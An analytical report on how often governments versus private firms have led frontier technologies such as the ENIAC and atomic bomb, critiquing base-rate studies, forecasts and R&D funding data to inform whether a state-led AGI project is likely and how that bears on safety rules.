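# Whether states or firms lead frontier technologies, and what that has meant for safety rules

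## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Some major technologies of the past century began as government projects, and others in companies, workshops and universities. The atomic bomb came out of the Manhattan Project, which the United States government started, paid for and ran during the Second World War. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, comes from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, puts industry's share of the notable AI models of 2025 at over 90%.

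*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes this as a break with history, since governments played a large role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Some people want governments to play a large role again. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Others would leave development to companies and focus on regulating them.

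Two questions about the past underlie that disagreement. How often have governments led the development of major new technologies, and how often have private firms? And did who led affect how soon binding safety rules arrived, or how well anyone could enforce them? Government leadership could plausibly help or hurt safety, because a government that builds a technology can order the work to stop but also has to police itself.

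### When a government counts as the leader

Governments have played a part in so many technologies that saying a government "led" one means little without specifying its role. As a funder, a government gives money for research and lets the researchers decide what to make. As a customer, it buys something a company has already developed. As a contracting authority, it signs an agreement specifying what an outside organisation, the contractor, must deliver, and it can extend the work or let it lapse. As an owner, it holds title to the laboratory, the machine or the patents. As a regulator, it restricts what builders may do and punishes violations, without building the technology itself. These roles occur in many combinations. For instance, the US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, while a private partner operates it.

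The ENIAC, which the US Army regards as the first operational general-purpose electronic digital computer, shows how much the answer depends on the role one picks. In 1942 the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland could not keep up with demand for firing tables, which gunners need to aim. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out one 60-second trajectory, and about six requests for new tables came in each day (Moye, 1996, *ENIAC*). That autumn John Mauchly, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a memorandum sketching an electronic machine that could do the work, an idea he had developed with the engineer J. Presper Eckert. The Army signed a contract with the university in June 1943, initially committing $61,700, which had grown to $486,804.22 by the end.

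The idea came from a university, and university staff designed and built the machine. The contract obliged the university to give the government a royalty-free licence to any patents, but the engineers' employment agreements did not clearly assign their inventions to the university. The university therefore needed Eckert and Mauchly's cooperation to grant the Army that licence, and in return it let them have the commercial rights. They resigned in March 1946 to pursue those rights. This part of the history comes from *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp.* (1973), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota judgment that struck down the ENIAC patent. If leading means supplying the idea, employing the engineers or holding the patents, it is fair to say that the government did not lead.

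The Army's files support the opposite answer. In *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, Kempf (1961), a historical officer at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, describes how Lieutenant Colonel Paul Gillon, the officer responsible for the project, settled an argument about ENIAC's memory. Mercury delay lines would have stored more, but Gillon insisted on an older, better-tested circuit because the Army needed a working computer soon. He got a separate contract for a later machine that would use the delay lines. The ENIAC contract ran mostly in six-month periods, so the Army could have let the work lapse at any renewal. The Army had exclusive control of the finished machine from the last day of 1945. The opening sentence of *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) credits the computer to Army Ordnance and mentions no university.

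*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasting study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts an AI project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when development starts and stops, and also acquires a copy of the final model that it can deploy as it sees fit. The study requires both because an AI system can do harm during development as well as after release. The same test can be applied to other technologies. A *state-led project* is one in which a government decides whether development starts and stops and takes possession of the result, even if a contractor does the work. A *firm-led project* is one in which a private company makes those decisions, even if public money or public research helped.

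This strict test excludes arrangements that many people would call government control. Suppose the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and may halt it, but never does, and the company then releases the model itself. Anderson-Samways and Delaney exclude this case because the government never acquires the model. They also exclude a law that makes companies hand over a copy of any model with certain military uses, because the government had no say over the model's development. A government that passes the test may have used its own laboratory, hired a willing contractor, brought several laboratories into a consortium or compelled a firm by law. It may also have nationalised the project, or taken it into government ownership, partway through.

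By this test the ENIAC was a state-led project with a university as contractor. Some projects were neither state-led nor firm-led, because an inventor or a university laboratory made the decisions. Leung (2019), in *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence*, allows for this by including researchers as a third actor, alongside the state and firms, in a model of the politics of such technologies. The labels describe individual projects, and a technology can develop through many of them. For example, Mauchly visited John Atanasoff in Iowa in 1941, before the ENIAC project, to discuss Atanasoff's work on an electronic computer, and after leaving the university he and Eckert formed a company to build more machines.

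### Counting past cases

How often governments have led frontier technologies is a *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, used as a starting estimate for a new case. For example, an insurer who knows only a new driver's age starts with the share of drivers that age who crashed last year, then adjusts the estimate as they learn more. The *reference class* is the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate, which in this example is drivers of that age.

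The difficulty is deciding which cases are "similar enough". The insurer could instead have looked at drivers in the same town, or drivers of the same car, and got a different figure. With AI the choice is much wider. AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that improves over a long period, spreads to many uses and changes many industries, as the computer did. It is also a dual-use technology, with both beneficial and harmful uses. It may cost as much as the largest public works, and it follows a long line of earlier AI systems. Anderson-Samways and Delaney treat a shared feature as relevant if one would expect it to be associated with the outcome. For instance, a technology with many profitable uses should attract companies, while a hugely expensive one should attract governments, which have more money than any single firm. The government-led share of the US innovations in their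 data ranges from 23% to 78%, depending on the class.

How each case is scored also affects the result, especially when the list is short. *Will the US government control the first AGI*, a base-rate study on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines control more loosely, as the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. It scores the digital computer 0.33 on a scale from 0 (no US government control) to 1, because several actors developed it under different arrangements. If the score were based on the ENIAC alone and used the stricter two-part test, it would be 1. In a list of 27.5 cases, that change would raise the government's share by more than two percentage points.

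The same study classes the ENIAC's builders as mainly academics, but the people of the Manhattan Project as mainly government workers, whatever their other affiliations. Its author says these were quick judgments, and the distinction is hard to defend because the government commissioned both projects and received the results. A reader of the study raised a deeper objection, that if credit goes to whoever had the founding idea, no government could ever count as leading AI, because the idea of neural networks came from a handful of researchers decades ago. Judging leadership by who has authority over a particular project avoids that problem, but requires specifying the project.

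Even a carefully made base rate leaves out whatever is specific to the new case. For AI, that includes who leads today and the current relationship between governments and companies.

### Measuring the safety rules

Finding out whether safety rules changed depending on whether a state or a firm led requires making the same measurements on technologies as different as nuclear reactors and gene splicing. These measurements describe each technology's *safety regime*, which consists of the rules meant to prevent harm from the technology and the bodies that inspect, investigate and punish. Three dates show how quickly a regime took shape, and four tests show its *enforceability*, or how far compliance with its rules can be compelled.

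| Measure | What to establish |
|---|---|
| First working use | The year someone first relied on the technology for a practical result, as opposed to a test or a demonstration |
| First binding rule | The year of the first safety rule that those who build or operate the technology could not lawfully ignore |
| Separate regulator | The year from which a body that neither builds, funds nor promotes the technology enforced safety rules |
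| Whom the rule binds | Every builder and operator, or only some of them |
| Who inspects | An outside body with a right of entry, the builder's own staff, or nobody |
| What penalty follows | A fine, a prosecution, a lost licence, a lost grant, or nothing |
| Who can see the facts | The public, the inspectors, or only the builder |

The *regulatory lag* is the number of years between a technology's first working use and the first binding rule on it. Both dates need to be defined carefully. For example, two American courts put the first practical use of the ENIAC computer in different years. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Sperry Rand Corp. v. Bell Telephone Laboratories, Inc* (1962), chose 7 August 1946, when the machine calculated a complete firing table for an anti-aircraft gun, and treated all earlier use as testing. The US District Court for the District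 of Minnesota chose 10 December 1945, when scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory began using the machine to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible.

The Minnesota date is better here. The Minnesota court sat on more than 135 days, heard scientists who had taken part in the Los Alamos work, and found that the results had been useful, whereas the New York judge decided on affidavits and exhibits after one day of trial. A technology can also do harm as soon as somebody relies on it, even for a purpose its sponsor did not intend. The two dates for the ENIAC are only eight months apart, but for other technologies the gap could be decades. *Will the US government control the first AGI* concedes that its years of invention do not all mark the same stage. Lags would mean very little if they started from the scientific breakthrough for one technology and from mass production for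 another.

The rule that ends the lag can be binding but narrow. A *funding condition* is a safety rule that binds only those who accept a government's money, and the penalty for breaking it is losing that money. A company that never applied for a grant can ignore it. Both the year of such a rule and the year of the first rule that applied to everyone are worth recording.

The last of the four tests is probably the easiest to overlook. Inspectors cannot enforce rules if they cannot see what happened, and both governments and companies keep secrets. The Army declassified the ENIAC's general principles in December 1945 but, at its sole discretion, kept some circuits and design details confidential until February 1947. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable AI models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training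 time for some of their most resource-intensive systems.

None of these measurements alone can show that who built a technology affected its safety rules. Governments have often led in wartime and on weapons, so a rule may have been late or secret more because of the war than because a government built the technology.

The dates and the tests need separate scores because rules written quickly are not always enforceable. A government that builds something can write safety rules for its own staff on the first day, which makes the lag very short. But it can also choose the inspectors, decide whether anyone is punished for a breach, and classify the records. Later rules may be stronger if accidents have taught inspectors what to look for and there are established companies to license and fine.

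Firm-led technologies can also get quick, weak rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training. These companies had to tell the government about their plans and report the results of their tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the order didn't require companies to run any specific test or to report when any particular capability emerged, so they chose what to look for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

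## Counts of past inventions and the forecasts built on them

Two studies count how often the US government led the development of important technologies. The base-rate study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 puts the share at 28%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in 2025, gives a combined estimate of 59%.

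The two counts are not independent. Bill Anderson-Samways, who wrote the IAPS study with Oscar Delaney, compiled an unpublished list of inventions in 2023, and the Forum study used it with some changes. Agreement between the counts would therefore have been weak confirmation. They differ by a factor of two, and most of that difference must come from which cases each study kept and how it scored them.

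### The Forum count

The borrowed list runs from 1886 to 2023 and totals 27.5 technologies. It includes general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a serious scientific field set itself and reached, and dual-use technologies. For US government control, the laser (1960) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) score 0, and the first synthetic virus, a poliovirus made in 2002, scores 1. Technologies with several developers working under different arrangements get fractional scores. The scores add up to 7.7, which is 28% of 27.5.

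The other 72% includes inventions led by universities, lone inventors and foreign governments as well as firms, so it is not the share that firms led.

Even if every score is right, the list is too short to give a precise rate. If the 27.5 cases were a random sample from a much larger set of important inventions, a standard method for small samples (the Wilson interval) would give a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 47%. The cases are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

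The Forum author also split the list in two ways, by whether the country was at war and by how much the project cost.

| Group of inventions | US-controlled | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or cold war | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peace | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

"War or cold war" here means the two world wars and the Cold War. The author left out smaller wars because they threatened the country less. The author used these rates to make two illustrative forecasts for AGI, giving slightly more weight to the next ten years than to all later ones. The chance of US government control is 30% if the next ten years are a cold war with China and later years are mostly peaceful, and 20% if the next ten years are peaceful.

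The difference between war and peace is much less certain than these forecasts suggest. It is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17 (the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 / 15.5 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 12), so the 95% interval runs from about −17 to +48 points. If war made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The Forum author also points out that the split more or less divides the list into one long stretch of the twentieth century and everything else, so anything else peculiar to that stretch could explain the gap. The author still thinks war is the best explanation, because many of the wartime projects had an explicit military purpose. That view is reasonable, but it rests on knowledge of the individual projects and gets little support from the percentages.

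The split by cost is even weaker, because only eight inventions count as expensive. To compare projects from different eras, the author took each one's cost as a share of the economy at the time and counted it as expensive if the same share of today's economy would exceed a billion dollars. If one of the three government-controlled inventions in this group were scored differently, the government-controlled share would fall to 25%, and the gap with cheaper projects would vanish. The author still gives the expensive cases triple weight because frontier AI is expensive (the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $780 million), which raises the overall rate of government control from 28% to 31%.

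Two other findings have the same weakness. The author saw no clear decline in government control over time, apart from a possible spike around 1945. But the chart groups inventions in threes, so a single invention can move a bar by 33 percentage points, and a real decline could easily go unnoticed. The author also estimates that contractors finished only 22% of the government-controlled inventions and government employees the rest. That figure is 1.67 cases out of 7.71, and it depends on counting Manhattan Project staff as government employees. Counting the atomic bomb as one full contractor case would raise it to about 35%.

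### Two disputed scores

A reader who commented on the Forum study called its data "sketchy" and picked out two scores. The aeroplane gets a 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were working for the US government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also gets a 0, although the government started, directed and mostly funded the Human Genome Project. Changing both scores to 1 gives a total of 9.7 out of 27.5, which raises the overall rate from 28% to 35%.

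The change does more harm to the comparison of war and peace, because the whole apparent effect of war depends on how one scores two inventions. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and scientists decoded the genome around the turn of this century, so both count as peacetime cases. Adding them brings the peacetime total to 4.33 out of 12, or 36%, slightly above the wartime rate.

The author replied that nearly all the scores came from Anderson-Samways, who had given a reason for each. For the aeroplane, Anderson-Samways treated the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time, as the inventors. The author accepted that the scores were approximate and that readers might dispute some of them, but expected them to be about right on average.

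That answer works for the aeroplane. Military contracts signed some forty years after the first flight show that the government led a later stage of aviation, but they don't change who led the invention. The answer works less well for the genome, because the government's role came before the result. But a score of 1 would overstate that role, because other countries shared the cost. A fraction is easier to defend than 0 or 1, and any fraction leaves the overall rate between 28% and 32%.

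The reader also complained more broadly that the list mixes very wide entries, such as nanotechnology, with very narrow ones, such as extending the range of hosts a virus can infect. It includes the Standard Model of particle physics but omits quantum mechanics, relativity and neural networks. The author put most of the omissions down to lack of time. The author argued that mixing early breakthroughs with finished products may be a fair comparison, because nobody knows which step will be decisive for AGI. The author also described a better method, which neither study used. It would score government control separately at each stage of each technology, then weight the stages by how much they are likely to matter for AGI.

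### The IAPS count

Anderson-Samways and Delaney reused their two-part test of government leadership to score 35 American innovations, sorted into five reference classes.

| Reference class | Why AI might resemble it | State-led share |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Effects on many industries | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult, with an uncertain payoff | 63% |
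| Dual-use technologies | Beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Very high cost | 78% |
| Past AI developments | Direct ancestors of the new systems | 23% |

The cases come from lists that other people had made for other purposes. The general-purpose technologies, for instance, come from a 2005 book on economic growth by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, and the dual-use technologies from a review of Canadian research policy. Borrowing lists stops researchers from choosing cases that suit their conclusion. The past AI developments come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group, and include only American models that Epoch deemed historically significant and that had more than 1,000 citations.

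The 35 cases are spread over five classes, so each class has about seven, or a few more where one technology belongs to several classes. In a class of eight, changing one score moves the share by more than 12 points. The order of the classes makes sense, with the most expensive projects at the top and past AI at the bottom, but differences like that between 57% and 63% mean nothing.

The combined figure of 59% is a prediction from a linear regression. Anderson-Samways and Delaney estimated how much each feature, such as being dual-use or very expensive, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership. They then predicted the result for a new technology with AI's features, treating all five classes as equally informative. The figure is neither the share of the 35 innovations that the government led nor the average of the five classes, which would be 52%. The 90% interval runs from 21%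 to 88%, wide enough to include both the Forum study's 28% and a high chance of government leadership.

### Why the two counts differ

The two-part IAPS test of control is stricter than the Forum author's, so fewer cases should pass it, which should have made the IAPS figure lower. All-or-nothing scoring has the opposite effect, because a project like the ENIAC computer, which scores 0.33 in the Forum count, can count as a full case of government leadership.

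The additional classes don't explain much of the gap between the two studies either. Megaprojects and past AI appear only in the IAPS study, and one has a very high share while the other has a very low one. The three classes that both studies used still average 53% in the IAPS data, nearly twice the Forum rate.

The gap most likely arises because Anderson-Samways and Delaney dropped every technology that was not developed solely in the United States, while the Forum author kept such cases and counted any without US government control as zeros. For example, neither the US government nor American companies had a part in inventing the automobile in 1886. Raising the share from 28% to 53% purely by deleting zeros would require removing about 13 of the 27.5 cases. That is plausible, since Anderson-Samways and Delaney name 21 exclusions across the three shared classes, including antibiotics, the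 structure of DNA and mustard gas, and at least a dozen of them date from after 1886.

The Forum rate is the share of important inventions worldwide that the US government led. The IAPS rates cover only inventions made in the United States, so they are more relevant to an AI system that an American organisation is going to build. Neither study measures how often governments in general have led, because a British or German state project scores 0 in the Forum count and is excluded from the IAPS one.

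The two studies also define an expensive project differently, which helps explain why one arrives at 38% and the other at 78%. The IAPS threshold for a megaproject is 0.1% of US economic output. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper on whether a state might one day race to build AGI, Levin and Maas calculate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of output at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year. The IAPS threshold is therefore around $20 billion, twenty times the Forum study's $1 billion. Very few private organisations have ever been able to spend $20 billion on one project, but $1 billion is more attainable. Levin and Maas point out that the largest technology companies could have afforded big scientific projects such as the Large Hadron Collider, which cost about $475 million a year to build, even though governments paid for them. The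 megaproject class also comes from an archive of infrastructure costs, and governments commonly build infrastructure whether or not it involves new technology.

### What the lists leave out

Both counts include only inventions that worked. Levin and Maas describe a state project that failed, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, trying to build what would now be called AGI. Lists of great inventions leave out this project and the many companies that failed at something similar. The omission matters fairly little for predicting who will build a technology, assuming somebody does, because that forecast is also about a success. It matters more for safety rules, since a project can cause harm, and need rules, without achieving its goal.

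The count also selects for fame. The Forum author acknowledges that it omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter aircraft. Adding them would shift the government share in opposite directions. Counting CRISPR as 0 and the F-35, which nine countries developed together, as 1 would give 8.7 out of 29.5, or 29%. Secrecy is more worrying because it probably makes the government share too low. Governments can classify what they invent, as Britain did for more than two decades with its discovery of public-key cryptography, and a classified invention cannot become famous. The requirement of 1,000 citations makes this worse for the AI class. Researchers can't cite a system they have never heard of, so the 23% figure for past AI could miss classified government work altogether.

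A count of who led depends at least as much on the stage of development counted as on the choice of inventions. Levin and Maas argue that governments tend to come in late because money speeds up a project only once somebody has broken the problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. In their example, the US government could have spent 40% of national output on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. By 1942 physicists had a list of well-defined tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, so a vast budget could buy rapid progress.

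If that account is right, a count of first breakthroughs will favour universities and individual inventors, while a count of first large working systems will favour whoever could pay for the engineering, which in the past was often a state. The same technology can reasonably be counted either way, so the disagreement about the aeroplane reflects a wider problem with these lists and is a good reason to distrust any single percentage taken from them.

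### The forecasting workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected their cases to inform a forecast. In a three-hour online workshop, they asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy whether a government-led project would build the first AI system of a particular kind. The experts had worked at places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

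AIR-10 is a hypothetical AI system that would make leading AI research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, it could be tested by randomly assigning some teams to work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, and others to work for one week with the new system. If judges who don't know which team did what rate the results as equally good, the system qualifies. Speeding up large training runs or hardware design does not count. Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035.

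The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Each participant first made a private forecast and wrote down their reasons. Participants then saw one another's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at the historical data, discussed it with a facilitator from the research organisation RAND, and made a final forecast. They did not have to agree, and the organisers averaged the final forecasts.

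Participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34% on average. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster, and these ranges averaged 11% to 61%. The organisers tried three other statistical ways of combining the answers and got broadly similar results.

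Participants divided the 34% among five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form of project | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rival companies may not cooperate |
| Single willing contractor | 9% | The company gains funding and legal protection | Other companies are just as competitive |
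| Government laboratory throughout | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in computing power and talent |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could force quick action | Politics is against it, and staff might resign |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might pull ahead | Companies are already trying to build it |

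The two voluntary forms make up about two-thirds of the total. They are also the most common in the historical data, which contained no nationalisations. The Defense Production Act gives the government a legal way to compel companies, and the government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic, but participants thought the politics would have to change a great deal before anyone tried it on an AI company.

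The 34% excludes cases where the government acquires the system only after a company has finished it, which three of the eleven considered more likely. The chance that the government ends up with a copy of the first AIR-10 is therefore higher than 34%, perhaps much higher, but the workshop didn't estimate it. Four participants thought the technology might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. One suspected that officials wouldn't notice this milestone: "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

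If there were a government-led project, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. The experts' average was again higher than the forecasters', at 53% against 40%. The corresponding share in the historical data, averaged across the classes, is 77%. The organisers calculated that figure after the workshop, so participants did not see it there.

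The historical data changed the forecasts only a little. Eight of the eleven participants raised their main forecast because of it, and those who said which class had persuaded them mentioned megaprojects most often. But the final average was 34%, far below the 59% that the data suggested. Individual changes were small on average, and participants ended up no more certain than they began, with ranges about 50 points wide before and after. These results are better evidence of the data's limited influence than Anderson-Samways and Delaney's finding that initial forecasts explain 90% of the variation in final ones. That figure would be just as high if everyone had raised their forecast by 20 points.

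The forecasters may have been right to discount the data on past inventions. They knew things about the present that the data didn't include, above all that companies already had the staff and the computers. But there were only eleven of them, and the organisers recruited them partly through their own contacts. There is also little evidence that methods of this kind work over decades, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite only two studies. The 34% is best treated as informed opinion, adjusted slightly for history.

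### Public forecasts

The public forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, give governments a smaller chance. Since November 2021 the site has hosted a question on whether the research group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. The combined forecast was 10% from 90 people in October 2024 and 11.2% from 94 people a year later. By mid-2026 it was 11%, compared with 87% for a for-profit corporation. The forecast's steadiness is not strong evidence that it is right, because the number of forecasters grew by only four in a year. The question also stays open to forecasts until the end of 2039 and is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2099, so people have little reason to keep their answers up to date.

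Forecasts on other questions on the site are similar. In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) stood at 15% for a government and 76% for a for-profit organisation, though the probabilities for all the options added up to 106%. At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that a nationalised organisation would develop the first AGI, slightly more than they had given government projects of every kind two months earlier. A nationalised developer would presumably count as a government project, so either the forecasters read the questions differently or few of them compared the two. Differences of a few points between these forecasts are not worth interpreting.

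The gap between 11% and the workshop's 34% is too large to dismiss in that way, but the questions differ. The Metaculus question covers the whole world, sets no 2035 deadline and concerns AGI, a different milestone from AIR-10. The forecasters also differ, and the workshop's policy experts, who had worked in or close to government, gave the highest estimates. Some published predictions of a government AGI project go well beyond theirs.

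A government could also intervene without building the first AGI. Metaculus listed a question, alongside one by the user will_aldred (2024), on whether the US government will take control of any American AI company or project before 2029. In November 2025, the forecast from 80 people was 20%. This is compatible with the 11%, because the government might take over a company that is not in the lead, or take over the leader after the first AGI exists.

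## What funding and output records show

Unlike the invention counts, spending records don't depend on anyone's judgment of which inventions were important enough to include. Comparable yearly figures for American research and development (R&D) go back to 1953. They measure money rather than authority, so they are only indirect evidence of who led. Records of what the money produced, such as prizes, patents and AI models, are more direct evidence.

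### Who pays for American research

The federal government paid for more than half of American R&D in the 1950s and two-thirds of it at the 1964 peak, when spending on space was growing fast. Business overtook it in 1980 and paid for an estimated three-quarters in 2024. The figures up to 2000 come from *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding*, published by the National Science Foundation's statistics office, NCSES. The 2024 estimate comes from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* and the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026).

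| Year | Federal share of funding | Business share of funding | Share of the work done by business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 54% | 44% | 70% |
| 1964 | 67% | 31% | 68% |
| 1980 | 47% | 49% | 68% |
| 2000 | 25% | 69% | 75% |
| 2024 | 19% | 75% | 77% |

Federal R&D spending almost doubled between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars, but business R&D spending grew much faster. Federal R&D spending fell from 1.86% of economic output in 1964 to 0.62% in 2023.

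Companies were already doing most of the R&D when the government was paying for it, so 1980 was not the year they took over. In 1964, companies received 57% of federal R&D money, which covered about 56% of their R&D. In 2024, they received 19%, which covered less than 5% of their R&D.

The decline in the federally funded share of company R&D is better evidence about leadership than the crossover, because a company working under a government agreement may be a contractor on a state-led project, while a company spending its own money very rarely is. The decline also narrows the reach of safety conditions that apply only to federally funded work. Such conditions would have covered more than half of company R&D in 1964, but would cover less than a twentieth today.

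Who pays also depends on the stage of the work. In 2023 business funded 88% and the government 11% of experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or improved products and processes. In 2024 the government was still the largest funder of basic research, which has no particular application in view, with 40% against 34% for business. Development makes up two-thirds of all R&D spending, so the overall totals mostly reflect who funds it. Business is also gaining in the earlier stages. NCSES reports that the federal share of basic and applied research together fell from 45% in 2010 to 34% in 2022.

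R&D is also a much wider category than frontier technology. It includes many modest improvements to existing products, so business's 75% share does not measure how many major new technologies firms led. Companies also differ in what they count as R&D. In the NCSES survey covering 2023, some stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition, which lowered the national total enough to weaken comparisons with earlier years.

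### Prize-winning products

*Where Do Innovations Come From?* (Block and Keller, 2008), written for a Washington think tank, examines products instead of spending. *R&D Magazine* has given awards to 100 new products every year since 1963. Developers nominate their own products, and outside juries assess them. Block and Keller randomly chose three years from each of four decades between 1971 and 2006 and classified all 1,200 winners from those years by the kind of organisation behind them.

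Private firms working without a public partner developed 83 of the 97 American winners in 1971 and 27 of 88 in 2006. According to the study's summary, large firms acting alone produced about 80% of American winners in the 1970s, and partnerships between organisations have produced about two-thirds in recent decades.

The 80% figure does not match the study's own data. Firms in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, won only 29 to 40 awards a year on their own in the three 1970s samples, or roughly 40% of the American total. Single private firms of every size averaged 67 awards, a share much closer to 80%. Awards did shift away from firms working alone, but many of those firms in the 1970s were not large.

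Block and Keller also traced funding for two of the years. They found federal money behind 41 winners in 1975 and 77 of the 88 American winners in 2006. The 77 consist of 61 products from public or mixed organisations and 16 from private firms. For 1975, the same categories contain 14 and 23 products, which add up to 37 rather than 41, but a difference of four does not affect the trend. Block and Keller used a looser test for private firms in 1975, counting any firm that got at least 1% of its revenue from the government. For 2006, they required evidence that the money had gone to the unit that developed the product, so these counts probably understate the increase.

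This is puzzling because the federal share of R&D spending fell from 52% to 28.5% over the same period. Part of the explanation is that large companies closed or shrank their central laboratories under pressure from shareholders and foreign competitors. Meanwhile, Congress and federal agencies pushed public laboratories to bring their discoveries to market and started programmes for small firms. Federal laboratories took part in about 35 winning products a year in the study's last two decades, often with a company that would sell the result. Lawrence Livermore alone won seven awards in 2006, four of them with small or medium-sized firms.

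The awards favour clever devices over better manufacturing methods, and they leave out most weapons, which are secret and not for sale. The study therefore misses the sector where governments most often lead.

### What "some federal funding" means

The economist Mariana Mazzucato later used the same figure to make a much stronger claim, writing that 77 of the 88 most important innovations between 1971 and 2006 had been "fully dependent on federal research support". In a 2016 Nintil essay, *Where do innovations really come from?*, José Luis Ricón objects that Block and Keller had found only that the winners received some federal funding. Mazzucato's dates are also wrong, because the 88 are the American winners of a single year.

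Ricón also disputes the classification. Block and Keller credited the public partner if a company worked with a university or a federal laboratory. They also classed young firms as public or mixed if the firms had come out of universities or government laboratories with federal research support. Many such firms get grants from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which sets aside part of federal agencies' research budgets for small companies. Past and present recipients accounted for about a quarter of American winners in the 2000s. Ricón argues that these companies chose their own projects and did the work themselves, so a product should count as public only if it would not have existed without the grant.

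His own count for 2006 gives 53 winners to the private sector, 27 to the public sector and 27 to mixtures of the two. The count includes foreign firms and adds up to 107, although the magazine gave only 100 awards, so it only weakly supports his conclusion that most winners were private. His count for 2015 gives stronger support, with 61 private, 26 public and 11 mixed winners.

Ricón is right that a company's own project can still be firm-led if it receives a grant. Products that federal laboratories helped to develop come closer to being state-led, and they make up about 40% of recent American winners. That figure is probably too high as an estimate of the state-led share, because many of these products were joint projects in which a company may have made the main decisions. But it may also leave out some state-led products, because the magazine did not record when a defence company had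 developed its product under a military contract.

### From public research to private patents

Patents show the same division between early and late stages. The National Science Board reports that businesses received 85% of the US patents granted to American owners in 2024. But American companies wrote few of the scientific articles that patents draw on and cite. The patents granted that year to American and foreign owners contained about 642,000 such citations. American academics wrote 29% of the cited articles, American business researchers 7%, and foreign authors 56%.

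These figures show who wrote the cited articles, not who funded them. NCSES's spending data imply that the federal government funded about half of American university research in 2023. If that was also true of the cited articles, about 15% of the citations are to university research that the US government funded. This rough estimate leaves out articles by scientists in federal laboratories and anything foreign governments funded. It also reflects medicine more than computing, because biology and health made up 57% of the American academic articles cited. A citation is only a sign that research may have contributed to an invention, and the inventor might have succeeded without it.

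### Who builds frontier AI

Companies dominate the output of AI research far more than they dominate R&D spending. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's index, companies made 87 on their own and five with universities. A university made one, and other kinds of organisation made the remaining two. Even if governments built both, their share would be only about 2%. The list comes from Epoch AI and, like the older Epoch data in the IAPS count, cannot include systems that governments have kept secret.

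Companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity also rose, from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Governments and universities ran many of the leading machines in 2019. Their total computing power then grew 1.8-fold a year, but that of companies grew 2.7-fold.

The most powerful known AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips and used as much power as 250,000 households. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, puts its hardware cost at $7 billion. The US government committed $194 billion to R&D in the 2024 financial year, including about $47 billion for basic research across all fields, so Colossus's hardware cost about 15% of a year's federal basic research budget. American companies spent $65 billion on AI R&D in 2023, more than that entire basic research budget.

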